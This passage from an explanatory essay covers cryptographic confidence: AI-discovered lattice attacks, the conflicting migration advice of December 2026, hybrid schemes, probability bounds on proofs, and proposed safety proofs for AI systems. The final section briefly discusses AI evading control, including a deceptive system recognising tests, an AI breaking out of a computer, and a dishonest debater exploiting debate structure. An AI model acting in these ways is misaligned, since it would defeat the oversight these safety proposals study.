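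The same work increased confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no improved attack on them using classical or quantum computers, and its other three papers strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. It is stronger evidence than an ordinary lack of published attacks because the same model had just found a new attack on a neighbouring problem. How much stronger depends on how much effort went into the search. CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, because outsiders cannot judge the strength of the evidence without those figures.

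Giving up the symmetry makes public keys much larger. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, has a public key of about 9,600 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM's smallest. The difference would hardly matter to a bank encrypting a few archives that must stay secret for 50 years, but it is a serious burden for a website that sets up millions of connections an hour.

### What the responses cost

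*Larger parameters* are the simplest response, and they work when the attack still takes exponential time. They could not have saved SIDH but could have protected HAWK and Rainbow from the known attacks, though those two schemes would have lost the efficiency that made them attractive. For ML-KEM, using larger parameters adds little overhead. Moving from the smallest version to the largest raises the public key from 800 to 1,568 bytes and, because it raises the rank, also adds a great deal of protection against Anthropic's attack.

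A *hybrid* combines two schemes that rest on different assumptions, so it fails only if both schemes fail. For key agreement, the two computers run both schemes and hash the two resulting secrets into one key. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of SIKE and an elliptic-curve method called X25519 on real web traffic. Anyone who recorded that traffic can now break the SIKE part in about an hour, but still has to break X25519 to read it.

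Hybrids have become normal since then. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network, usually together with an older algorithm. Adding X25519 takes little extra data, since its public key is only 32 bytes, but there is more code to write and check. If ML-KEM is broken, the hybrid is only as secure as the older algorithm. X25519 uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that Valsorda suspects AI has weakened, and a large quantum computer would break it. A hybrid of ML-KEM with a code-based scheme would avoid these weaknesses but have much larger keys. A second scheme adds less confidence the more likely the two are to fail together.

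A hybrid signature protects users only if the software requires both signatures to be valid. Software that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker scheme, but programmers are tempted to write it that way because old devices cannot check the new signatures.

*Replaceable schemes* prepare a system for attacks that nobody has found yet by letting an operator swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding everything around it. In his account of the National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December 2026, Otto stresses ease of replacement as much as the strength of any algorithm, because equipment that an agency buys today may run the same cryptography for years. The advisory tells operators to list every public-key algorithm they use, modernise the systems that issue certificates, and decide what to do about equipment that they cannot update. Listing comes first because operators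 cannot replace an algorithm they do not know they are using, which was Microsoft's problem with MD5 in its licensing service.

Making algorithms replaceable creates a risk, because two computers that support several algorithms have to agree on one, and an attacker may interfere with the choice. In the Logjam attack of 2015, researchers altered the opening messages of a connection so that both sides used a 512-bit key exchange, even though the servers also supported stronger options. The 512-bit option dated from old American export rules, and many servers still supported it. The designer therefore needs to authenticate the negotiation and to delete old algorithms as well as add new ones. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web connections, does both, and moving to it is another of the advisory's steps.

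*Withdrawal* is easy before anyone uses a scheme. No deployed system used HAWK, so no user had to change anything after the attack. Long public competitions are meant to find attacks at this stage. NIST's deadline for withdrawing SHA-1, which was widely used, is 2030, 25 years after the 2005 attack. Withdrawing an encryption scheme also doesn't protect encrypted data that an attacker has already copied. Replacing a signature scheme is less urgent, since a verifier can stop accepting the old scheme before anyone can forge its signatures. This is why ML-KEM, which is used for encryption, is already in wide use while the signature scheme ML-DSA is only starting to appear.

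### Conflicting advice in December 2026

Within three days, users received advice that appeared to conflict. On 1 December, Ryan, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, told people who already used the lattice standards, "Right now, do nothing." A day later, NSA told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

The advisers' conflict arose mostly because they were talking about different assumptions. Ryan and CIRG were discussing the published attack on lattices, while the agencies were responding to weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed privately. On 2 December it was still unclear whether these were the same thing, as *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted, and Chowdhary linked the lattice papers to the government's warning. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the private findings were unrelated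 to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Since the published attack concerns the new cryptography and the private findings concern some of the old, someone who confused them might have put off the move to ML-KEM and stayed with the systems that the warning was about.

| | CIRG, 30 November | Ryan, 1 December | US agencies, 2 and 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published lattice papers | Published lattice papers | Mostly private disclosures |
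| Already using ML-KEM | Use the highest level the application can support | Change nothing for now | Standards unchanged |
| Still using older public-key systems | Continue the move | Watch for official guidance | Speed up the move |
| In case of later attacks | Hybrids, replaceable schemes, more varied standards | Prepare to change if the standards do | An inventory and replaceable schemes |

Ryan argued that rushing to change keys or algorithms was more likely to expose data than leaving them alone, because people make mistakes under pressure. CIRG, however, wanted users to move to the highest security level. CIRG's advice is better for a system that can switch versions with a tested setting, since the switch adds only a few hundred bytes, but Ryan's is better for a system that would need new code in a hurry.

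Ryan also told people planning to adopt ML-KEM to watch for guidance, and expected the experts to need weeks or months. NIST (2026) issued guidance two days later. After assessing Anthropic's results, it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them, starting with critical systems. It will also bring forward the dates for retiring older algorithms.

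The agencies' advice is harder to judge because they withheld the evidence. In a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity bodies, the NSA found no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, yet asked industry to upgrade it quickly. The guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet, according to Matishak and Martin. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST's statement names no algorithms and does not seem to address the private findings. Readers can't check which property fails or at what key size, so they have to judge the warning by who is giving it and what those agencies are doing themselves.

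Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have moved the migration of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads their statement as strong evidence that they do not consider the danger imminent. That fits the schedule, since a company that expected attacks within weeks would not wait until 2027. But rushing a costly migration would be odd if the weakness was likely to stay theoretical.

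Soghoian also worries that panic will lead to an upgrade on the scale of the Y2K repairs without the years of planning and testing, and that important systems will fail during the work. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended a measured approach for most users and told organisations with sensitive data to speed up. That distinction is sensible. A hospital that sends patient records over connections protected only by elliptic curves should add ML-KEM in a hybrid key exchange now. A login server whose users sign challenges with elliptic-curve keys has more time, as long as it replaces the keys before anyone can forge a signature.

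## Working out how much confidence the whole argument can carry

A hospital that adds ML-KEM to its connections still has to decide how far to trust the result. A security proof might limit an attacker's chance of success to one in a billion, but that limit applies only if the proof's assumptions hold, and the doubt about a single hardness assumption can be several per cent. The hospital can combine the two figures using elementary probability theory.

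### A limit on what the proof can support

Let F be the event that the system fails during some stated period, and let A be the event that every assumption holds throughout it. Since A is either true or false,

P(F) = P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A).

The proof supplies P(F | A), the chance of failure if the assumptions hold. Neither P(A) nor P(F | not A) can be more than 1, and replacing both of them with 1 gives

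P(F) ≤ P(F | A) + P(not A).

The chance of failure is therefore at most the proof's figure plus the chance that some assumption does not hold. If the proof's figure is one in a billion and the chance of a false assumption is one in a thousand, the sum is 0.001000001, so the owner can claim a failure chance of about one in a thousand. A better proof, with a figure of one in a trillion, would lower the sum by less than one in a billion, while halving the chance of a false assumption would nearly halve it.

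The sum combines two kinds of probability. The one in a billion describes luck, such as an attacker guessing a key, while the one in a thousand describes our uncertainty about a fact. The difference matters when someone is responsible for many systems. If a million websites each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, about a thousand would fail. If they all rely on one hardness assumption that we doubt to the same degree, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all million become vulnerable together, and otherwise none fails for this reason.

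The bound also assumes that failure is certain if an assumption is false. The collisions that researchers found in MD5 broke an assumption in HMAC's original proof, but nobody could forge messages authenticated with HMAC. An owner with a specific reason to think failure is less than certain can use a smaller value for P(F | not A).

### Flawed arguments about tiny risks

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the general argument in the context of global catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if it is flawed. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

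This is much lower than the bound of one in a thousand, because they did not assume that a flawed argument leads to disaster. Leaving out that assumption is reasonable for an asteroid or a particle accelerator, since an error in a safety report does not cause a disaster. It is less reasonable for a login system, because attackers look for false assumptions and exploit the ones they find.

Ord and colleagues estimated the rate of flawed arguments from retractions of medical papers. Journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals do not retract every flawed paper, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Medical papers are a poor guide to mathematical proofs, but the comparison suggests that it is not excessive to allow a one-in-a-thousand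 chance that an argument is flawed.

We can better estimate how much confidence an argument deserves by assessing its theory, model and calculations separately. In a security proof, these correspond roughly to the hardness assumptions, the modelling assumptions and the proof itself. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 is an example of a wrong model. Its designers understood the relevant physics but left out the reactions of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. A computer-checked proof like seL4's makes errors of calculation very unlikely, but it doesn't reduce doubts about the theory or the model.

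Small doubts accumulate in a long argument. In 1999 physicists calculated that the chance of a collider on Long Island producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions, and people could only ever observe a universe in which their own planet had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, five years after the collider started running, and still found the risk tiny.

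When a risk estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the total. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the combined estimate would be 0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the report's figure.

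A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. One suggestion is to work backwards from the risk that people would accept. For the Large Hadron Collider, an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people allows a chance of disaster of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and somebody would have to justify that number.

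The collider's physicists reduced the doubt in a better way, by giving several arguments. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would keep their electric charge, so natural collisions would already have revealed the danger, and that even stable, uncharged ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. Having three helps less if they could all fail for the same reason.

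### Assumptions that must all hold, and backups

Suppose a proof needs ten assumptions and we are 99% sure of each. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90.4%. Even if they are not independent, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of failing, which is 10%, so the chance that all ten hold is at least 90%. It could be as high as 99% if the assumptions would only ever fail together.

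When every assumption has to hold, wrongly treating them as independent therefore causes very little error, here less than half a percentage point. The size of the largest doubt matters more. If nine assumptions have doubts of 0.1% each and the tenth has a doubt of 5%, the total doubt is at most 5.9%, and removing all nine small doubts would only lower it to 5%.

A system with backups fails only if all of them fail, so wrongly assuming that they fail independently can make the system seem much safer than it is, as with the seven keys hidden on one disk.

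### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the versions vote on each answer. Engineers had hoped this would give software independent backups. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the main assumption, that the versions fail independently, in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

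Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to determine from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a shared set could have removed the same fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested 28th program.

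Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that independent failures would have coincided on about 127 inputs. The observed number is 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain it.

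About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Shared faults occurred across both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

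Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and several former students objected that this was not proper N-version programming. They blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, where the 82 early faults included only one identical pair.

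*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that the UCLA group counted identical faults, but a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input. Two quite different faults can both cause failure on a difficult input. The reply also reports finding no sign that the UCLA group had tested independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested independence on 20 programs written with a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected it.

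Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the independence assumption failed for this problem, and they were right. Their critics conjectured that a stricter process would have done better, but had not run the experiment needed to show it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor changes to how people developed the programs would probably not have helped much.

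Voting still reduced the number of failures. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed on about one, given those individual rates. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use voting but would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about 40.

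Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models failed on exactly the same inputs.

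Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for using the method. Most of the benefit came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Nearly a third of all possible groups of three programs still failed, typically on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three shared the same mistake.

### Two encryption schemes with a shared weakness

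In a hybrid, each of the two encryption schemes is a backup for the other. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing during the period that matters. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

Now suppose that 2 of each scheme's 5 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a faulty random-number generator that supplies both keys. With probability 2%, both schemes fail together. In the other 98% of cases, each fails by itself with probability 0.03/0.98, or about 3.06%, which keeps its total at 5%. The chance that both fail is

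0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.021.

That is 2.1%, more than eight times the figure for independent schemes. The table gives the result for other sizes of shared cause.

| Part of each scheme's 5% that comes from a shared cause | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| 0.5 points | 0.7% |
| 1 point | 1.2% |
| 2 points | 2.1% |
| All 5 points | 5% |

If a shared cause accounts for 2 percentage points of the chance that both schemes fail, making the schemes perfect in every other respect would reduce that chance only from 2.1% to 2%. The designer should work on the shared cause instead, for example by drawing the two keys from separately built generators.

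Failures can also be linked without a shared flaw. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that if one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Something similar may apply to encryption. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out poor or good at breaking public-key schemes, and each scheme has a 1% chance of failing if AI is poor at it and a 9% chance if AI is good at it. Each scheme's overall chance of failing is then 5%. If two schemes fail independently in either case, the chance that both fail is the average of 0.01<sup>2</sup> and 0.09<sup>2</sup>, which is 0.41%, rather than the 0.25% found by multiplying 5% by 5%.

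### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Testing the finished system can replace these judgements when the claim is modest. It would take too long for very strong claims, such as the requirement that critical aircraft systems have no more than one catastrophic failure in 10<sup>9</sup> hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

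Testing a system for 10<sup>9</sup> hours would take about 114,000 years, or 114 years with 1,000 copies running at once. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is within the permitted 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, the tester would need about three times as many hours, all without a failure. A system that fails at a constant rate r has a probability of e<sup>−rt</sup> of running for t hours without failing, so a system with three times the permitted rate would still have a probability of e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%, of completing 10<sup>9</sup> hours without a failure.

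Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for an observer who knows only that a system has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t), so it has an even chance of running for another t<sub>0</sub> hours. After a year without failure, its chance of running for a further 10<sup>9</sup> hours is about one in 114,000.

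Testing cannot establish independence at these levels either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together in about 3 of every 10<sup>10</sup> hours. If they actually fail together once in 10<sup>7</sup> hours, a 100-year test would still have a better than 90% chance of producing no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

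Most of aircraft makers' confidence in the critical software they certify comes from knowing how it works. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how this knowledge reduces the testing needed. If engineers are already 95% sure that the software has no critical faults, n hours without a failure can justify expecting about 10n more. Early in an aircraft's life, the makers also need assurance only for a few aircraft over a few months, so about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. Experience in service can then support longer claims. But the 95% usually comes from proofs, reviews and the record of similar designs, so the engineers still have to justify a judgement about their assumptions.

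Computers can now simulate much longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that doubt then shifts to whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers is right. They also regret that nobody collects statistics on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. These statistics would be a much better basis than retractions of medical papers for the doubt in the bound.

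Random testing has a further weakness when there is an attacker, because the attacker chooses the inputs. Okta's login error could occur only with usernames of at least 52 characters. Such usernames might almost never occur in ordinary use, but anyone who knew about the error could look for them.

### Numbers or a search for objections

Engineers record such judgements in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence such as test results. Assessors disagree about whether to attach numbers to the claims.

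One argument for expressing confidence as a number is that words are ambiguous. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of officials who interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the American invasion of the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Numbers also help decide how much work a less critical system needs. Rushby (2017) notes that a standard for aircraft software sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for some of the least critical. Without a measure of confidence, it is hard to say what the other 45 would add.

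The simplest numerical methods are to multiply the confidence in all the supporting claims or to add up the doubts, as in the bound. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both but now advise against them for general use, because the resulting confidence falls as the argument grows, whatever its structure. With 50 supporting claims at 99% each, multiplication gives 61%. Adding a second, independent check of the same property lowers the figure further, because the check is counted as one more thing that could be wrong. Their new method takes into account why each claim is there, so a claim that acts as a backup raises confidence. The bound is still correct for a list of assumptions that must all hold, but someone has to check that the list contains no backups.

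*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The proposers had usually given one example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment or checking past cases. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids the report's counterexamples, which is less than showing that it predicts real failures. They also acknowledge the danger of false precision. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, while engineers had serious but unquantified worries about the seals in cold weather.

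Earlier research found that the extra work of using quantitative confidence assessment methods also discourages engineers from adopting them. Diemert and Weber (2026) therefore modelled how this work grows with the size of the argument in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main approach, Assurance 2.0, relies less on numbers. Each step of the argument must be deductive, so that the supporting claims, if true, guarantee the conclusion. Assessors then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, if the claim is that a server never stores a typed password, finding one in the server's log would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater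 is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as learning that nobody searched the crash reports for passwords.

The engineers must answer each defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the approach's manifesto, says the finished case also lists the defeaters they have answered, so a later reader can see what they considered. The engineers may stop when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

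That is a demanding standard, and nobody can check directly whether a case meets it. For SIDH, a search for defeaters before 2022 should have recorded Petit's attack on unbalanced versions of the scheme, but would probably not have found the theorem that broke it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tried the method on an AI system, notes that users also have to set their own thresholds for how much doubt is too much.

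The two approaches work best together. Searching for defeaters finds assumptions missing from the list, which no calculation can do. Assessors can then use rough numbers to see which of the remaining doubts are large enough to matter. If they cannot decide whether a doubt is 1% or 3%, they can calculate the total with both, and any claim that holds only with the lower figure is too strong.

### A model statement

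The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks for explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. The statement below makes such a claim for a login system that issues its own passwords and stores them using salts and a slow hash function. The percentages are illustrative, except for the doubt about the hash function. That figure comes from the earlier calculation for an assumption that has survived 20 years, with an initial doubt of 10%. It includes any weakness that people could find, even one already found and kept secret.

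*Claim.* If a thief copies the server's disk once during 2027, there is at most a 6% chance that the thief can use the copy to log in to any account before the year ends.

*Outside the claim.* Malware on users' computers, fake login pages, eavesdropping, and thieves who can change what is on the server.

If the assumptions hold, the thief makes at most 2<sup>60</sup> guesses at passwords with 80 bits of entropy and succeeds with a probability of about one in a million.

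*Assumptions.*

| Assumption for 2027 | Doubt | Basis | Event that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find an input that matches a stored hash with less work than guessing | 1.5% | Twenty years of published attacks | A preimage attack on more rounds than before, or an official warning about the function |
| The generator picks each password at random from 2<sup>80</sup> strings and never repeats a salt | 0.5% | Outside review of the code and its source of randomness | A repeated salt, or any change to the generator |
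| The thief makes no more than 2<sup>60</sup> guesses | 0.5% | At 10,000 guesses a second, this would take 3.7 million machines a year | A chip on sale that guesses 100 times faster |
| No typed password remains on the disk | 1% | A search of logs and crash reports for test passwords | A password in any file, or a new logging tool |
| The program accepts only the correct password | 0.5% | A computer-checked proof, and tests with very long inputs | Any change to the program or its compiler |
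| The list leaves out nothing that matters | 2% | Two outside teams searched for defeaters | A break of a similar system for a reason not listed here |

*Total.* The doubts add up to 6%. The one in a million is too small to affect the result.

The statement expires on 31 December 2027, even if nothing has happened by then. To renew it, the owner must estimate every doubt again, because attackers' computers and methods will have improved.

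The security manager checks for the listed events each month. If one occurs, the manager has seven days to revise the doubt and the total, or withdraw the claim.

The assessor signs and dates this judgement: "I have examined this argument and the evidence for it, and I judge the system adequately secure for staff accounts that give no access to patient records." The wording follows a form in slides by NCC Group (2024).

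## Assumptions in proposed safety proofs for AI systems

The login system's owner could point to twenty years of published attacks on the hash function, but nobody has a comparable record for an AI system that plans and acts on its own. Developers "cannot yet guarantee" that such systems will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Some researchers hope to provide that guarantee with proofs, either about a system's effects on the world or about the behaviour that a training method rewards. Both kinds of proof depend on assumptions that can be listed and sorted in the same way as those for passwords.

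### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is humanity's best tool for controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want powerful hardware to run only software that comes with a proof that it meets an agreed specification. An AI may write the software and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a checker for one formal language, Metamath, takes only 300 lines of Python. People would therefore not need to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

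One proposal gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders its DNA from a laboratory and spreads it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that AI could not yet write the necessary proofs, but they expected it to do so soon. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, many of them checked in Lean, confirm much of that forecast. The harder problem now is choosing a theorem whose truth would make people safe.

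They also argue that proof is the only way to be sure of control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof. From this and the finite number of states in a computer, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful AI may well find it.

The last step in Tegmark and Omohundro's argument doesn't follow, because a system can be safe in practice even though a way to defeat it exists. There is always a way to defeat a login system, for example, because an attacker might type the right password at the first attempt. The system is secure only because finding the password is infeasible, which depends on a hardness assumption. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs such assumptions too, since its hardware would check digital signatures before acting. They are still right that a proof would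 be worth having.

### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the 17 researchers who set out a broader programme, "guaranteed safe AI", in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The programme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification if the world behaves like the model.

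They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but after engineers developed better theory, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. They argue that testing alone cannot give similar confidence in AI, partly because a deceptive system might recognise the tests.

*The world model* has to include every effect that matters to the specification, and nobody can prove that it does. Engineers can write adequate models by hand for an aircraft controller, but a machine would have to learn a model of an economy or an ecosystem from data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough because, for example, whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells.

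One proposal is to account for errors in the model by including uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε at one in a million, this bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. To get 99.9% for a million steps, ε must be about one in a billion. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion steps without an error.

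The tests would also have to resemble the situations in which the AI uses the model. A system that searches for the plan with the best predicted result tends to pick plans whose results the model overestimates, so it may encounter the model's errors far more often than random tests do. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) also concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety. Errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback, and can persist when the system updates itself.

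*The specification* has to match what people mean by "safe". A rule that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials would still let in a thief who has guessed someone's password. Tegmark and Omohundro say this rule is quite easy to specify. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because the harm depends on what the user does next. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

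The world model must also cover people, whose behaviour nobody can predict accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest proving safety for a whole range of possible behaviours. That range must be wide enough to include what people really do, but if it includes a user who turns ordinary chemistry advice into a weapon, the proof may fail for every useful chatbot.

*The verifier* is the easiest part to trust when it only has to check a formal proof. The remaining assumption is that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of unsolved problems includes detecting every physically possible form of tampering and building sensors with proven accuracy. If a device erases its keys when it detects tampering, attackers can disable it by tampering with it.

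When no proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of the probability of harm that converges to the correct value as computation increases. This guarantee is only asymptotic, so whoever must approve the system can't tell how far off the estimate may be when the computation stops.

### Critics and supporters

Critics object mainly to the world model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that present theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

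Biology is a more serious difficulty. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proofs about the effects of DNA would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Critics also note that an advanced simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, but a model of a virus's effects might have to cover a whole human body for years.

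They also compare the proposals with current uses of formal verification. Engineers used it on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain design errors in the computer, but it did not rule out a defective transistor or prove that the rover would land safely.

Supporters accept that the rarity of such proofs is some evidence that they are hard to produce, but argue that AI is rapidly getting better at mathematics and that stronger attackers will make proofs more necessary. However, improving AI's ability to prove theorems does not provide the missing facts about cells that a proof would need.

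Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be able to predict its results, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This underestimates the defender's task, because the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the proof must cover every plan the AI might choose.

They also reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true and a good reason to write the model down, but making the beliefs explicit does not make them more likely to be correct.

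*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that learn a simplified model of an environment and measure how far the model departs from it. An agent can then check its plans against the model and allow for the error. This could work well for a warehouse robot whose owner controls its surroundings. The measurement is less useful for a new virus or a financial panic, because there is little data from the situations that matter.

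The two sides come closest to agreeing about ordinary software. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build verified programs, but does not regard this as a substitute for work on AI safety. People can write a specification for an operating system like seL4, and a proof that the code meets it would make it harder for an AI system to break out of a computer.

### Training by debate

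Another kind of proof aims to show that a system trained with a particular method will usually give correct answers. Such a proof needs no model of the whole world. This is difficult because people can't reward correct answers to questions they can't judge.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate the answer to a question. For example, one system might write a large program and the other might claim that one of its functions is wrong. They argue about the function, then about one line in it, and finally about which version of a software library the line uses. A person can check the version without understanding the program.

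A dishonest debater can exploit the way the argument narrows. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example based on factoring. The dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two secret primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which one. The hardness of factoring therefore helps the dishonest debater, whereas hardness assumptions in cryptography protect the defender.

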